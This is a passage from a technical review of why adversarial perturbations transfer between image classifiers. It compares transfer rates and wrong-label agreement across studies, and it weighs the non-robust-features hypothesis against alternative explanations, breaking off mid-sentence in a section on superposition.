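| Try many images and keep the failures | – | – | 72–99% for photographs (Hendrycks and colleagues); 78–93% for generated pictures (Zhang and colleagues); over 99% for poses (Alcorn and colleagues) |
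| Follow the source model's gradients | 4–13% (Collins and colleagues); about 15% (Hwang and colleagues) | 17–53% (Collins and colleagues) | 37–60% with random wrong labels (Collins and colleagues) |

(The top row leaves out detectors, multimodal language models and the CLIP-type models of 2025.)

The bottom row supports the view that the type of change matters, although nobody has matched the sizes of the changes. Every attack in that row uses the source model's gradients, and transfer rises as the change becomes more visible, so an optimised image does not necessarily transfer poorly.

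The evidence that images found by selection transfer better than optimised ones is much weaker, though the right-hand column might suggest that they do. Zhang and colleagues required four source models to fail, whereas Collins and colleagues used one at a time. The pose rates are barely above the targets' ordinary error on random poses, and the targets differ from study to study.

Two of the six cells are empty, and the middle and right-hand cells of the bottom row come from a single study. The empty cell at the top left would be the most useful to fill. An experimenter could add many random patterns of limited size to a photograph, keep the ones that fool the source model, and test them on other models alongside PGD perturbations of the same size, so that only the search method differs. This might take a very large number of tries, because small random patterns rarely fool a classifier.

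## Do the fooled models make the same mistake?

Most of the transfer rates so far count any wrong label from the target model as a failure, but the specific wrong label is evidence about the cause. If both models respond to the same feature in an image, such as a texture that usually goes with "umbrella", they should tend to give the same wrong label. Their wrong labels should vary more if the image is merely hard to make out. On small perturbed images, models agree on the wrong label far more often than they would by chance. For natural photographs, most studies record only whether each model was right.

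People's guesses do vary more as pictures get harder. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed how people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The more a distortion lowered people's accuracy, the less two people who got the same picture wrong tended to choose the same wrong category, even after correcting for chance.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

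Suppose two models both mislabel an image, and w_j is the probability that a model which errs on it gives wrong label j. If the two choose independently, they agree with probability

$$A=\sum_j w_j^2$$

If two models misclassify a picture and each picks independently from K equally likely wrong labels, the chance A that they pick the same one is 1/K. This is 11% for CIFAR-10, which has nine wrong labels for each picture, and 0.1% for ImageNet, which has 999.

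Wrong labels are rarely equally likely, though. Suppose half of the models that misclassify a photograph of a terrier choose the same wrong breed, and the rest are spread evenly over ten others. Two of these models choosing independently would then agree with probability 0.5² + 10 × 0.05², or 27.5%. So agreement far above 0.1% may only mean that two breeds look alike.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed a corrected score called misclassification agreement, which applies Cohen's kappa to the wrong labels:

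$$\mathrm{MA}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_i p_i^A\,p_i^B$$

Among the images that models A and B both mislabel, p_o is the share that get the same label from both, and p_i^A is the share to which A gives label i. The score corrects for labels that both models overuse, but not for pictures with one obvious wrong label. If every photograph were like the terrier, but each had a different obvious wrong label, p_e would be close to 0.1% and two models that label images independently would still score about 0.27.

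### Same and different mistakes on perturbed pictures

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, distinguished two outcomes when an adversarial example made for a source model also fools a target model. They took pictures that both models label correctly and perturbed them until the source model erred. If the source model now labels a cat "dog", a target model that also labels it "dog" makes the same mistake, and one that labels it "frog" makes a different mistake.

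The experiments used three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (colour pictures) and STL-10 (colour pictures 96 pixels wide). Perturbations had a maximum Euclidean length of 1.0, 1.0 and 5.0 respectively, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 9/255, 5/255 and 8/255. For the two colour datasets, the models were two VGGs, two ResNets and a DenseNet, each trained three times.

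When an error transferred, both models usually made the same mistake. Pairs of models with a higher transfer rate also made the same mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because these shared mistakes make up most of the transferred errors.

The clearest numbers come from Waseda and colleagues, who ran a targeted PGD attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They computed the perturbations against ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG-16. In a second run, they computed the perturbations against ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together.

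| Perturbations computed on | ResNet-18 not fooled | VGG-16 not fooled | Different mistake | Same mistake | Same mistakes as share of transferred errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 414 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 | 63 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 1,988 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 | 80 |

In the first run, only 15% of the perturbations that fooled ResNet-18 also fooled VGG-16. When they did, VGG-16 gave the same wrong label as ResNet-18 63% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label for each picture, so resemblance between classes is unlikely to explain the agreement. The perturbations must have contained something that both models associate with the target label.

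Adding the second model made same mistakes much more common but did not lower the share of different mistakes. Among the pictures that fooled ResNet-18, that share rose from 5.5% to 7.2%. The count of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but far fewer pictures fooled ResNet-18 in the second run. Waseda and colleagues had expected different mistakes to become rarer, because a perturbation that has to work on two models should rely on features that many models use.

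Even two networks with the same design and starting parameters made different mistakes on about 20% of STL-10 pictures under a one-step targeted attack. The networks differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the pictures. Larger perturbations caused the networks to make the same mistake more often, but did not reduce how often they made different ones.

With more classes, fooled models make the same mistake less than half the time, at least under targeted attacks. In the supplement to the published version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), the same team used photographs of 100 variants of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737-700. When targeted perturbations made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16, the two models gave the same wrong label 9.4% of the time for a one-step attack, 6.0% for PGD and 9.8% for an iterated attack with momentum. The raw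 percentages exaggerate the contrast with CIFAR-10, because these rates are 6 to 10 times the 1% expected by chance, and the 63% on CIFAR-10 is also about 6 times chance.

Untargeted attacks on the aircraft images led the two models to make the same mistake much more often. When the models disagreed after a one-step untargeted attack, they tended to predict different aircraft from the same manufacturer, a partial agreement that a count of identical labels misses.

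### How shared features could lead to different labels

Waseda and colleagues attribute both outcomes to non-robust features. One perturbation can contain faint patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. If the source model relies more on the dog patterns and the target model more on the frog patterns, they will give different labels even though each has learned both sets.

The supplement gives a simplified two-class version in which two classifiers use the same features but a perturbation fools only one of them. Each of 1,000 weak features slightly favours the correct class. Classifier A gives them weights that rise from 1 to 1,000, and classifier B gives them the same weights in reverse order. If the features are informative enough, both are over 99% accurate on ordinary data. An attacker then reverses the first 500 features. These hold about 25% of A's total weight, so A keeps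 about 75 − 25 = 50% of its usual signal and is still right more than 90% of the time. They hold about 75% of B's weight, so B's signal falls to about 25 − 75 = −50% of its usual value and B is right less than 10% of the time.

Waseda and colleagues also tested whether one perturbation can contain features of two wrong classes. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture to make ResNet-18 give one randomly chosen label and VGG-16 another, and both models gave the intended labels for about 95% of pictures. Then, using a test from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), they relabelled every perturbed picture with the label meant for ResNet-18, trained new networks on the relabelled pictures, and tested those networks on ordinary pictures. They repeated this with the labels meant for VGG-16. Because the labels were random, only the perturbations could link them to the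 pictures.

New networks trained on ResNet-18's labels reached 51.3% and 53.9% on ordinary test pictures, well above the 10% that guessing would give. With VGG-16's labels, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% but a new ResNet-18 only 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues count all four results as above chance, though the last is barely so. The other three show that a single perturbation can contain useful features of two classes. But they built these perturbations to have that property, so the experiment doesn't establish that different mistakes ordinarily arise in the same way. They leave open whether some mistakes have another cause.

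### Which wrong labels perturbed ImageNet photographs receive

A different mistake may also have a simpler cause, which is that the perturbation weakens the evidence for the correct label and the target model then predicts the label it had ranked second. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) found a pattern consistent with this explanation in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They used seven models (five convolutional networks and two vision transformers) and 19,025 validation photographs that all seven labelled correctly. They perturbed the photographs with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 38/255, nearly five times the common 8/255, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the Euclidean length of the change small.

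The two attacks produced 289,244 perturbed images that transferred. For 71.1% of them, the target model's wrong label was already among its top five predictions for the unperturbed photograph. The top prediction for that photograph was correct, so a wrong label picked at random would be among the other four 0.4% of the time.

Both attacks pushed the source model towards a chosen wrong label. Ozbulak and colleagues define untargeted transfer as the target model giving neither that label nor the correct one. If their count follows this definition, the two models made different mistakes in all 289,244 cases, and the study cannot show how often models make the same mistake. The target's wrong label would also usually have depended more on the photograph than on the direction of the attack. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a chosen label transferred from a single source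 model at most 5% of the time on ImageNet.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's hierarchy to measure how often the wrong label came from the same group as the right one. The last column below is the rate for a wrong label picked at random.

| Group | Labels in group | Wrong label in same group (%) | Random wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6 | 12.9 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4 | 5.8 |
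| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6 | 4.2 |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3 | 1.2 |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4 | 2.3 |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Mechanisms are the exception, perhaps because the hierarchy groups them by function rather than appearance. Dogs make up 13% of the original photographs but 18% of the perturbed images that transferred. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many of these cases are plausible confusions and should not count as successful attacks in the same way as a misread road sign.

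Unperturbed photographs cause similar confusions. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) sorted 253 classes into ten broad groups, such as birds and cars. A ResNet-18 named the right group for 96.5% of pictures, while a network that had to name the exact class was right for 71.2%. This suggests that most ordinary errors stay within a group. Some of the wrong labels given to perturbed pictures are defensible. For *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), five crowd workers judged whether the network's label was relevant to each perturbed picture, and at least four accepted the label in 22% of cases.

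### Agreement on photographs

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models on unperturbed photographs. On average across all 2,145 pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies a transfer rate of about 69% for ordinary errors. All 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the photographs.

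But Mania and colleagues recorded only whether each model's answer was right or wrong. If one model calls a terrier a poodle and another calls it a broom, that counts as agreement. Their figures therefore show that models fail on the same photographs, but not whether they give the same wrong labels.

Newer studies of correlated errors mostly have the same limit. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 multimodal language models. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. On CIFAR-10, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found strongly correlated errors between two neural networks and between two methods based on decision trees.

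*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares the models' wrong answers. For each mistake a model made on a set of 500 clean images, the paper counted what share of the models from other groups gave the same wrong label. Mistakes shared by at most a quarter of those models were nearly five times as common as mistakes shared by at least three quarters. Many of the other models may have labelled the image correctly, so this doesn't mean that fooled models tend to give different wrong labels.

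The same study then perturbed the images. Under one set of perturbations, models kept a widely shared wrong answer 61% of the time and a rarely shared one 27% of the time. Under a second set, the figures were 19% and 6%. Widely shared errors were more stable, as one would expect if a strong cue in the picture caused them. But the comparison does not control for the models' initial confidence, and some of the shared answers may have been correct and the official labels wrong.

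That last problem is serious on ordinary ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that about 29% of the photographs it relabelled either contain several objects or belong to a category with synonymous labels. Models can also learn which of several valid labels ImageNet's makers tended to use. Without such a bias in the labelling, the best achievable accuracy on "desktop computer" would be about 30%, yet two strong networks both reached 71.1%. When a photograph's official label isn't the one usually chosen, two such networks could both give the usual label and be marked wrong, even though that label is also valid.

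ImageNet-A avoids much of this, since Hendrycks and colleagues chose distinct classes and pictures that each show only one. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) still found some errors due to overlapping classes among the dataset's animals and plants, but fewer than 22. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues measured misclassification agreement between pairs of models on ImageNet-A and three other collections of pictures and video. It correlated strongly with measures of the models' internal similarity, which supports treating agreement on wrong labels as a sign of shared processing.

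When filtering ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues capped how often the same confusion could appear, which removed many examples of the most common ones. Models probably agree most on those confusions, so they may agree less on ImageNet-A than on the hard photographs in the original pool.

### Why the two kinds of image cannot yet be compared

None of these studies uses the same models and the same list of labels to measure agreement on the wrong label for both kinds of image. The 63% agreement for perturbations comes from small images in ten classes, where two fooled models would choose the same wrong label 11% of the time by chance. The large comparisons of photographs use 1,000 classes, where that chance rate is 0.1%, and record only whether each answer was right. Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs, but their definition of transfer appears to exclude cases where models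 make the same mistake.

Even with a common list of labels, hard photographs and targeted attacks would differ in how the wrong label arises. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label at random, so two models giving that same label suggests that both responded to a feature the attack added. No one picks a wrong label for a hard photograph, so two models may agree on one because they learned the same misleading cue or because the object looks like something else. Untargeted perturbations are more comparable to hard photographs because they can push a picture towards whichever wrong class it already resembles.

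## Do shared non-robust features explain why perturbations transfer?

As the CIFAR-10 results suggest, a perturbation that transfers often contains features that both models associate with the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these are patterns people cannot see but which predict the labels of ordinary pictures. Models trained for accuracy tend to learn these patterns, so a perturbation that alters them to fool one model should fool others too. The paper's experiments are strong evidence that such patterns exist. The evidence that the patterns cause transfer is weaker, and later work suggests that they explain it for only some perturbations and some pairs of models.

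### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is γ-robustly useful if it still tends to match after the worst perturbation the attacker may apply to each image:

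$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and inf means the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

A faint feature can predict the label better than a prominent one. In an invented example, each picture consists of two measurements. Among dogs (y = +1), the first averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among cats, the averages are −1 and −0.1. After scaling, the first measurement has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89. An attacker who can move each measurement by 0.2 lowers the usefulness of the first only to 0.57, but that of the second to −0.89.

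Ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid the second measurement. Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this kind, in which the two classes follow bell-shaped distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier is then

$$C(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

If the two measurements vary independently, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance, which is 1 for the first and 40 for the second. A typical dog scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. After the attack it scores 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, and the classifier labels it a cat. A second classifier trained on entirely different pictures of dogs and cats would have nearly the same weights, because the means and variances would be nearly the same, so the perturbation would fool it too.

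### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

To test whether real image datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and used 100 steps of PGD to push every training picture towards a target label. They capped the Euclidean length of the change at 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2/255. They then gave each perturbed picture its target label, which made the new training set look mislabelled to a person, and trained a new network on it. Waseda and colleagues later adapted this test.

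In one version, they chose each target label at random. In the other, they shifted every label to the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They repeated both versions on restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet (%) |
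|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. (Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the restricted set, so always answering "dog" might score about 58% there, but neither relabelled training set would teach a network to do that.)

The shifted labels give a stricter test, because what a person sees in each picture now predicts the wrong label. A network that learned to call cat-shaped things "deer" would score close to zero on ordinary pictures. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time, so it relied more on the invisible changes than on the visible animals. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and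 the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Perturbations of this size rarely change an adversarially trained network's prediction, so the new network could learn little from them and learned to match the visible animals to the shifted labels.

A different mechanism could account for part of the result with random labels. A perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can push one slightly towards the target label. With random labels, nothing else in the picture predicts the label, so a network can learn from even a faint push if it recurs across thousands of pictures. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust to small changes. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so robust features account for some of the 63.3%, and nonlinear ones might account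 for more. After training on the shifted-label set, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The robust features in that set still point to the original class and so mislead the classifier, which makes the 43.7% the safer figure.

The definition itself has a weakness, because a feature can count as useful and non-robust even when everything useful in it is robust. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that the robust usefulness of a linear feature is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with the attack's budget and the feature's sensitivity. Suppose one feature has a usefulness of 0.8 and hardly moves under attack, while another, unrelated to it, has no usefulness and moves by 2. Their sum, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.8/√2, or 0.57, which the attack lowers to about −0.85. The sum therefore meets the definition, although all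 its usefulness comes from the robust feature.

Goh points out that the experiment with shifted labels distinguishes this case from the intended one, even though the definition does not. In this case, the attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, so a network trained on the relabelled pictures would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary pictures.

Another comment, by Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network is learning from the old one through its errors, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this restates their own hypothesis. A network's errors can teach another network to classify ordinary pictures only if those errors come from features that are useful for classification. If a network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs are often on green backgrounds,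 a second network trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

### From useful features to transfer

If perturbations transfer between models because the models use the same features, architectures that learn more from a ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easier for those perturbations to fool. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50 and measured how well each classified ordinary test pictures. They also trained the same architectures on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled them. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the shifted-label pictures.

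At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted transfer and found the same relationship. The targeted test is useful because a perturbation might cause an untargeted error just by damaging the picture, but damage alone is unlikely to produce the specific label the attacker chose.

The hypothesis predicted this relationship, but five architectures and one source model are little evidence for it. An architecture that processes pictures much as a ResNet-50 does would tend to rank high on both measures, whatever the similarity consists of. The relabelling experiment limits what the similarity can be. If all networks shared only a quirk unrelated to the content of pictures, perturbations could exploit it and transfer, but training on them would not teach a network to recognise ordinary deer.

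Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried the reverse and built perturbations that do not transfer. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source f, and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starts. Each step of his attack moves the picture towards the target label for the source and towards the correct label for the other ten:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x_t-\alpha\left(\nabla_x L(f,x_t,y_{\text{target}})+\mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla_x L(f_i,x_t,y)\right]\right)\right)$$

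He then tested the perturbed pictures on a new ResNet-18 that he had not used to make them. He also trained new networks on the pictures with shifted labels, as in the earlier experiment. The table gives all his results as percentages.

| Attack | Fools source | New model gives chosen label | After training: correct label | After training: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per value | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
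| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

(A Euclidean length of 2.5 corresponds to moving every value by about 12/255.)

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the source model almost every time but hardly ever fool a new one, and networks trained on them learn only the visible rule. He concludes that some adversarial examples are "bugs", errors peculiar to one trained network, and that PGD happens to find examples that are not bugs. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They also saw the result as support for their view of transfer, because networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer. When they added these perturbations to their plot of the five architectures, the new point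 fell on the same trend line.

That point is weaker support than it looks. Besides leaving out features of the target class, Nakkiran's attack rewards any change that makes the other ten networks more confident in the correct label, so the pictures may contain extra evidence for their original class. That alone would make it hard for a new network to learn the target class from them. The attack does establish that fooling a network doesn't require any feature that other networks share. Transfer also almost disappears on an eleventh network that wasn't used to make the perturbations, although that network had the same design as the rest.

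Nakkiran also gave an example where the data contain no fragile features. Every picture is nearly all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can tell the two classes apart even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised the wrong labels. An attacker could then change its answer on almost every test picture by moving the pixels by 0.01. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust. He reports no transfer rates for this case. They would be useful, because two networks that memorise the same wrong labels might well share some of the resulting errors.

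### Sorting perturbations with copies of the network

If both kinds of perturbation exist, the next thing to know is how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their predicted probabilities. Write this average as f̃. Their score compares f̃'s predictions on the original picture x and on the perturbed one:

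$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\rho_{y,\,y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. The denominator is the average distance between f̃'s predictions on two ordinary pictures, one from the original class and one from the attacker's target class. A score near 1 means that the copies' predictions differ about as much between the original cat and the perturbed cat as between a cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means that the perturbation hardly changes their predictions, so it probably exploits a bug in the attacked network alone.

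Crawford and colleagues ran a targeted PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50s and scored only the perturbations that fooled the attacked network. The table shows the percentage that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
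|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

With ordinary training, most of the successful perturbations at 1/255 look like bugs, but almost none do at 8/255. The network still labelled 66.5% of the pictures correctly at 1/255, so the bugs come from a minority of attempts. The smaller share of bugs at 8/255 fits the steep rise of transfer with size that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet. Sharpness-aware training removes many of the bugs, but altering the features that the copies share still takes a perturbation of about 3/255 on average.

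The score cannot show that shared features cause transfer, because it uses transfer between copies to detect whether a feature is involved. In one check that doesn't depend on that assumption, Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training to pictures perturbed at 16/255. The attacked network still gave the attacker's label 95.1% of the time for ordinary PGD perturbations, but returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time for perturbations made by Nakkiran's method. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fail to transfer, are therefore also fragile on the network they were made for, as expected if they exploit small irregularities in its loss.

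All four copies had the same design as the attacked network, which limits what we can infer from the score about other architectures. By this score, nearly every successful perturbation at 8/255 uses shared features. Yet at the same perturbation limit, transfer in Hwang and colleagues' tests fell from about 69% between retrained copies of a ResNet-50 to about 15% between different designs. The studies used different datasets and attacks, and a perturbation that scores just above 0.10 is far from changing a label. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the features shared by copies of one network are not common to all accurate networks.

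### Networks trained without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They started from a second kind of training set devised by Ilyas and colleagues, who paired each labelled picture with an unrelated one and altered the unrelated one until a trained network's last internal layer responded to both in almost the same way. The altered picture then received the labelled picture's label. If the network was trained ordinarily, the altered picture still looks much like the unrelated one and whatever predicts its label is mostly invisible, whereas an adversarially trained network makes the labelled object visible.

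Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary training on the first set gave 87.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Li and colleagues trained networks on both sets by supervised learning and by three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two altered copies of a picture alike; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. They then froze each network, trained a linear classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on unaltered pictures.

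The robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every method. The non-robust features kept 43% under contrastive learning and 31% under the worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, the non-robust features kept 64.5% under supervised learning and 14.1% with a diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning rather than real features of the images.

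The test may underestimate non-robust features. The most prominent content in each altered picture comes from the starting picture, which is unrelated to the label. Nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over that content, so results could be poor because the patterns are faint, even if they are predictive. Supervised networks did learn to recognise ordinary pictures from these patterns, which would be hard to explain if the patterns predicted nothing.

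Li and colleagues' perturbations transferred well between supervised networks of three designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. This result fits the shared-feature explanation, since networks that learn different features should not be fooled by the same perturbations. But it counts against the simpler version, in which any accurate model will find the non-robust features in the data. Engstrom and colleagues had already written in 2019 that some non-robust features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

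Studies disagree about whether the training method or the architecture matters more. Li and colleagues found that the training method had far more influence. Hwang and colleagues found that the architecture mattered more in their experiments, but they counted milder changes, such as different data augmentation, as changes of training method. They also included transformers, whereas Li and colleagues' three supervised architectures were all convolutional.

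### Why robust networks can be better sources

Perturbations often transfer better when they are made on an adversarially trained network, which has learned to rely less on features that a small perturbation can reverse. They should transfer badly if shared non-robust features were the whole explanation. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that making the source network slightly robust substantially improved targeted transfer, even between convolutional networks and transformers. Damage to the picture alone is unlikely to explain this, because the target network had to give the specific label the attacker chose.

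*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger contrast for untargeted transfer. The study used 500 ImageNet-style photographs that all the models labelled correctly. At a budget of 16/255, PGD perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average. Those made on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. The two source networks differ in architecture as well as training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

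Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a large perturbation budget exaggerates transfer, because a strong perturbation may spoil the picture for any model. At a budget of 4/255, with both networks ResNet-50s, perturbations made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6% of the photographs, and those made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one on 0.4%. The 5.6% figure understates the strict transfer rate, which counts only perturbations that fooled the network they were made on, because the robust network was fooled on only 32.2% of the photographs. The strict rate would be at most about 17%, if every picture that fooled the ordinary network had also fooled the robust one.

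The feature account can accommodate these results if "non-robust" always refers to a particular budget. Crawford and colleagues estimated that fooling a CIFAR-10 network by altering the features it shares with its copies takes an average change of about 3/255 for an ordinary network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. A feature that is robust at 4/255 may therefore be non-robust at 16/255.

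The same reasoning explains why perturbations transfer better from robust networks to ordinary ones than the other way around. An ordinary network uses both robust and fragile features, so it errs when a perturbation made on a robust network alters the robust ones. A robust network makes little use of fragile features, so perturbations made on an ordinary network have little effect on it. Goodfellow and colleagues' early results on digits showed the same asymmetry.

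Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each network was sensitive to. In ordinary networks, these pixels looked like scattered noise and differed from one network to the next. Adversarially trained networks were sensitive to pixels clustered on the objects in the picture, and different architectures agreed more closely. A perturbation made on a robust network may therefore transfer well because it concentrates on parts of the picture that nearly every classifier uses. Even so, perturbations at 4/255 transferred between robust networks on only 5.8% of photographs on average. Attacking each target directly fooled it on 14% to 42% of photographs. Transferred perturbations were about an eighth to a quarter as effective as direct attacks.

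The division between robust and fragile features may not be sharp either. Crawford and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on pictures meant to contain only robust features. Under perturbations of size 3/255, it was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful perturbations at 8/255 used features that copies of the network shared, so fragile features had returned. They propose that robust features are partly made up of many fragile ones, and that an unconstrained network will learn the fragile parts separately.

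### Explanations that need no fragile features

A theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, implies that accurate models must share some perturbations whatever features they use. It assumes that a smooth generator g makes each image from a list z of d random numbers, each with a standard bell-shaped distribution. The simplest case has two equally common classes and two classifiers that agree on almost every image. The lists that both classifiers call "dog" then hold about half of the total probability. For any set that large, the lists within distance r of it hold a share of at least

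$$\Phi(r)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{r}e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

With r = 2, this is 97.7%, and the same holds for the lists that both call "cat". So for at least 95% of images, a move of length 2 or less leads to an image that both classifiers put in the other class. The move is fairly short, since a typical list has a length of about √d, which is 10 when d is 100. If the generator is smooth, the image also changes by only a limited amount. The two classifiers share the perturbation simply because they agree about nearly all images, including the one at the end of the move.

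The theorem guarantees only that a shared perturbation exists. It doesn't guarantee that PGD will find one, or that the change will be too small to see, since the perturbed image may be a picture of an actual dog. Ilyas and colleagues add that theories of this type cannot fully explain what happens in practice, because people can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. The theorem also applies equally to any two classifiers that agree this closely, so it doesn't explain why PGD's perturbations should transfer better between two random starts than between two architectures or training methods.

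Another account places the weakness in how networks store features. A network may represent more features than it has internal dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Let w_i be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i its strength in the picture. The network then reads the strength of feature i as

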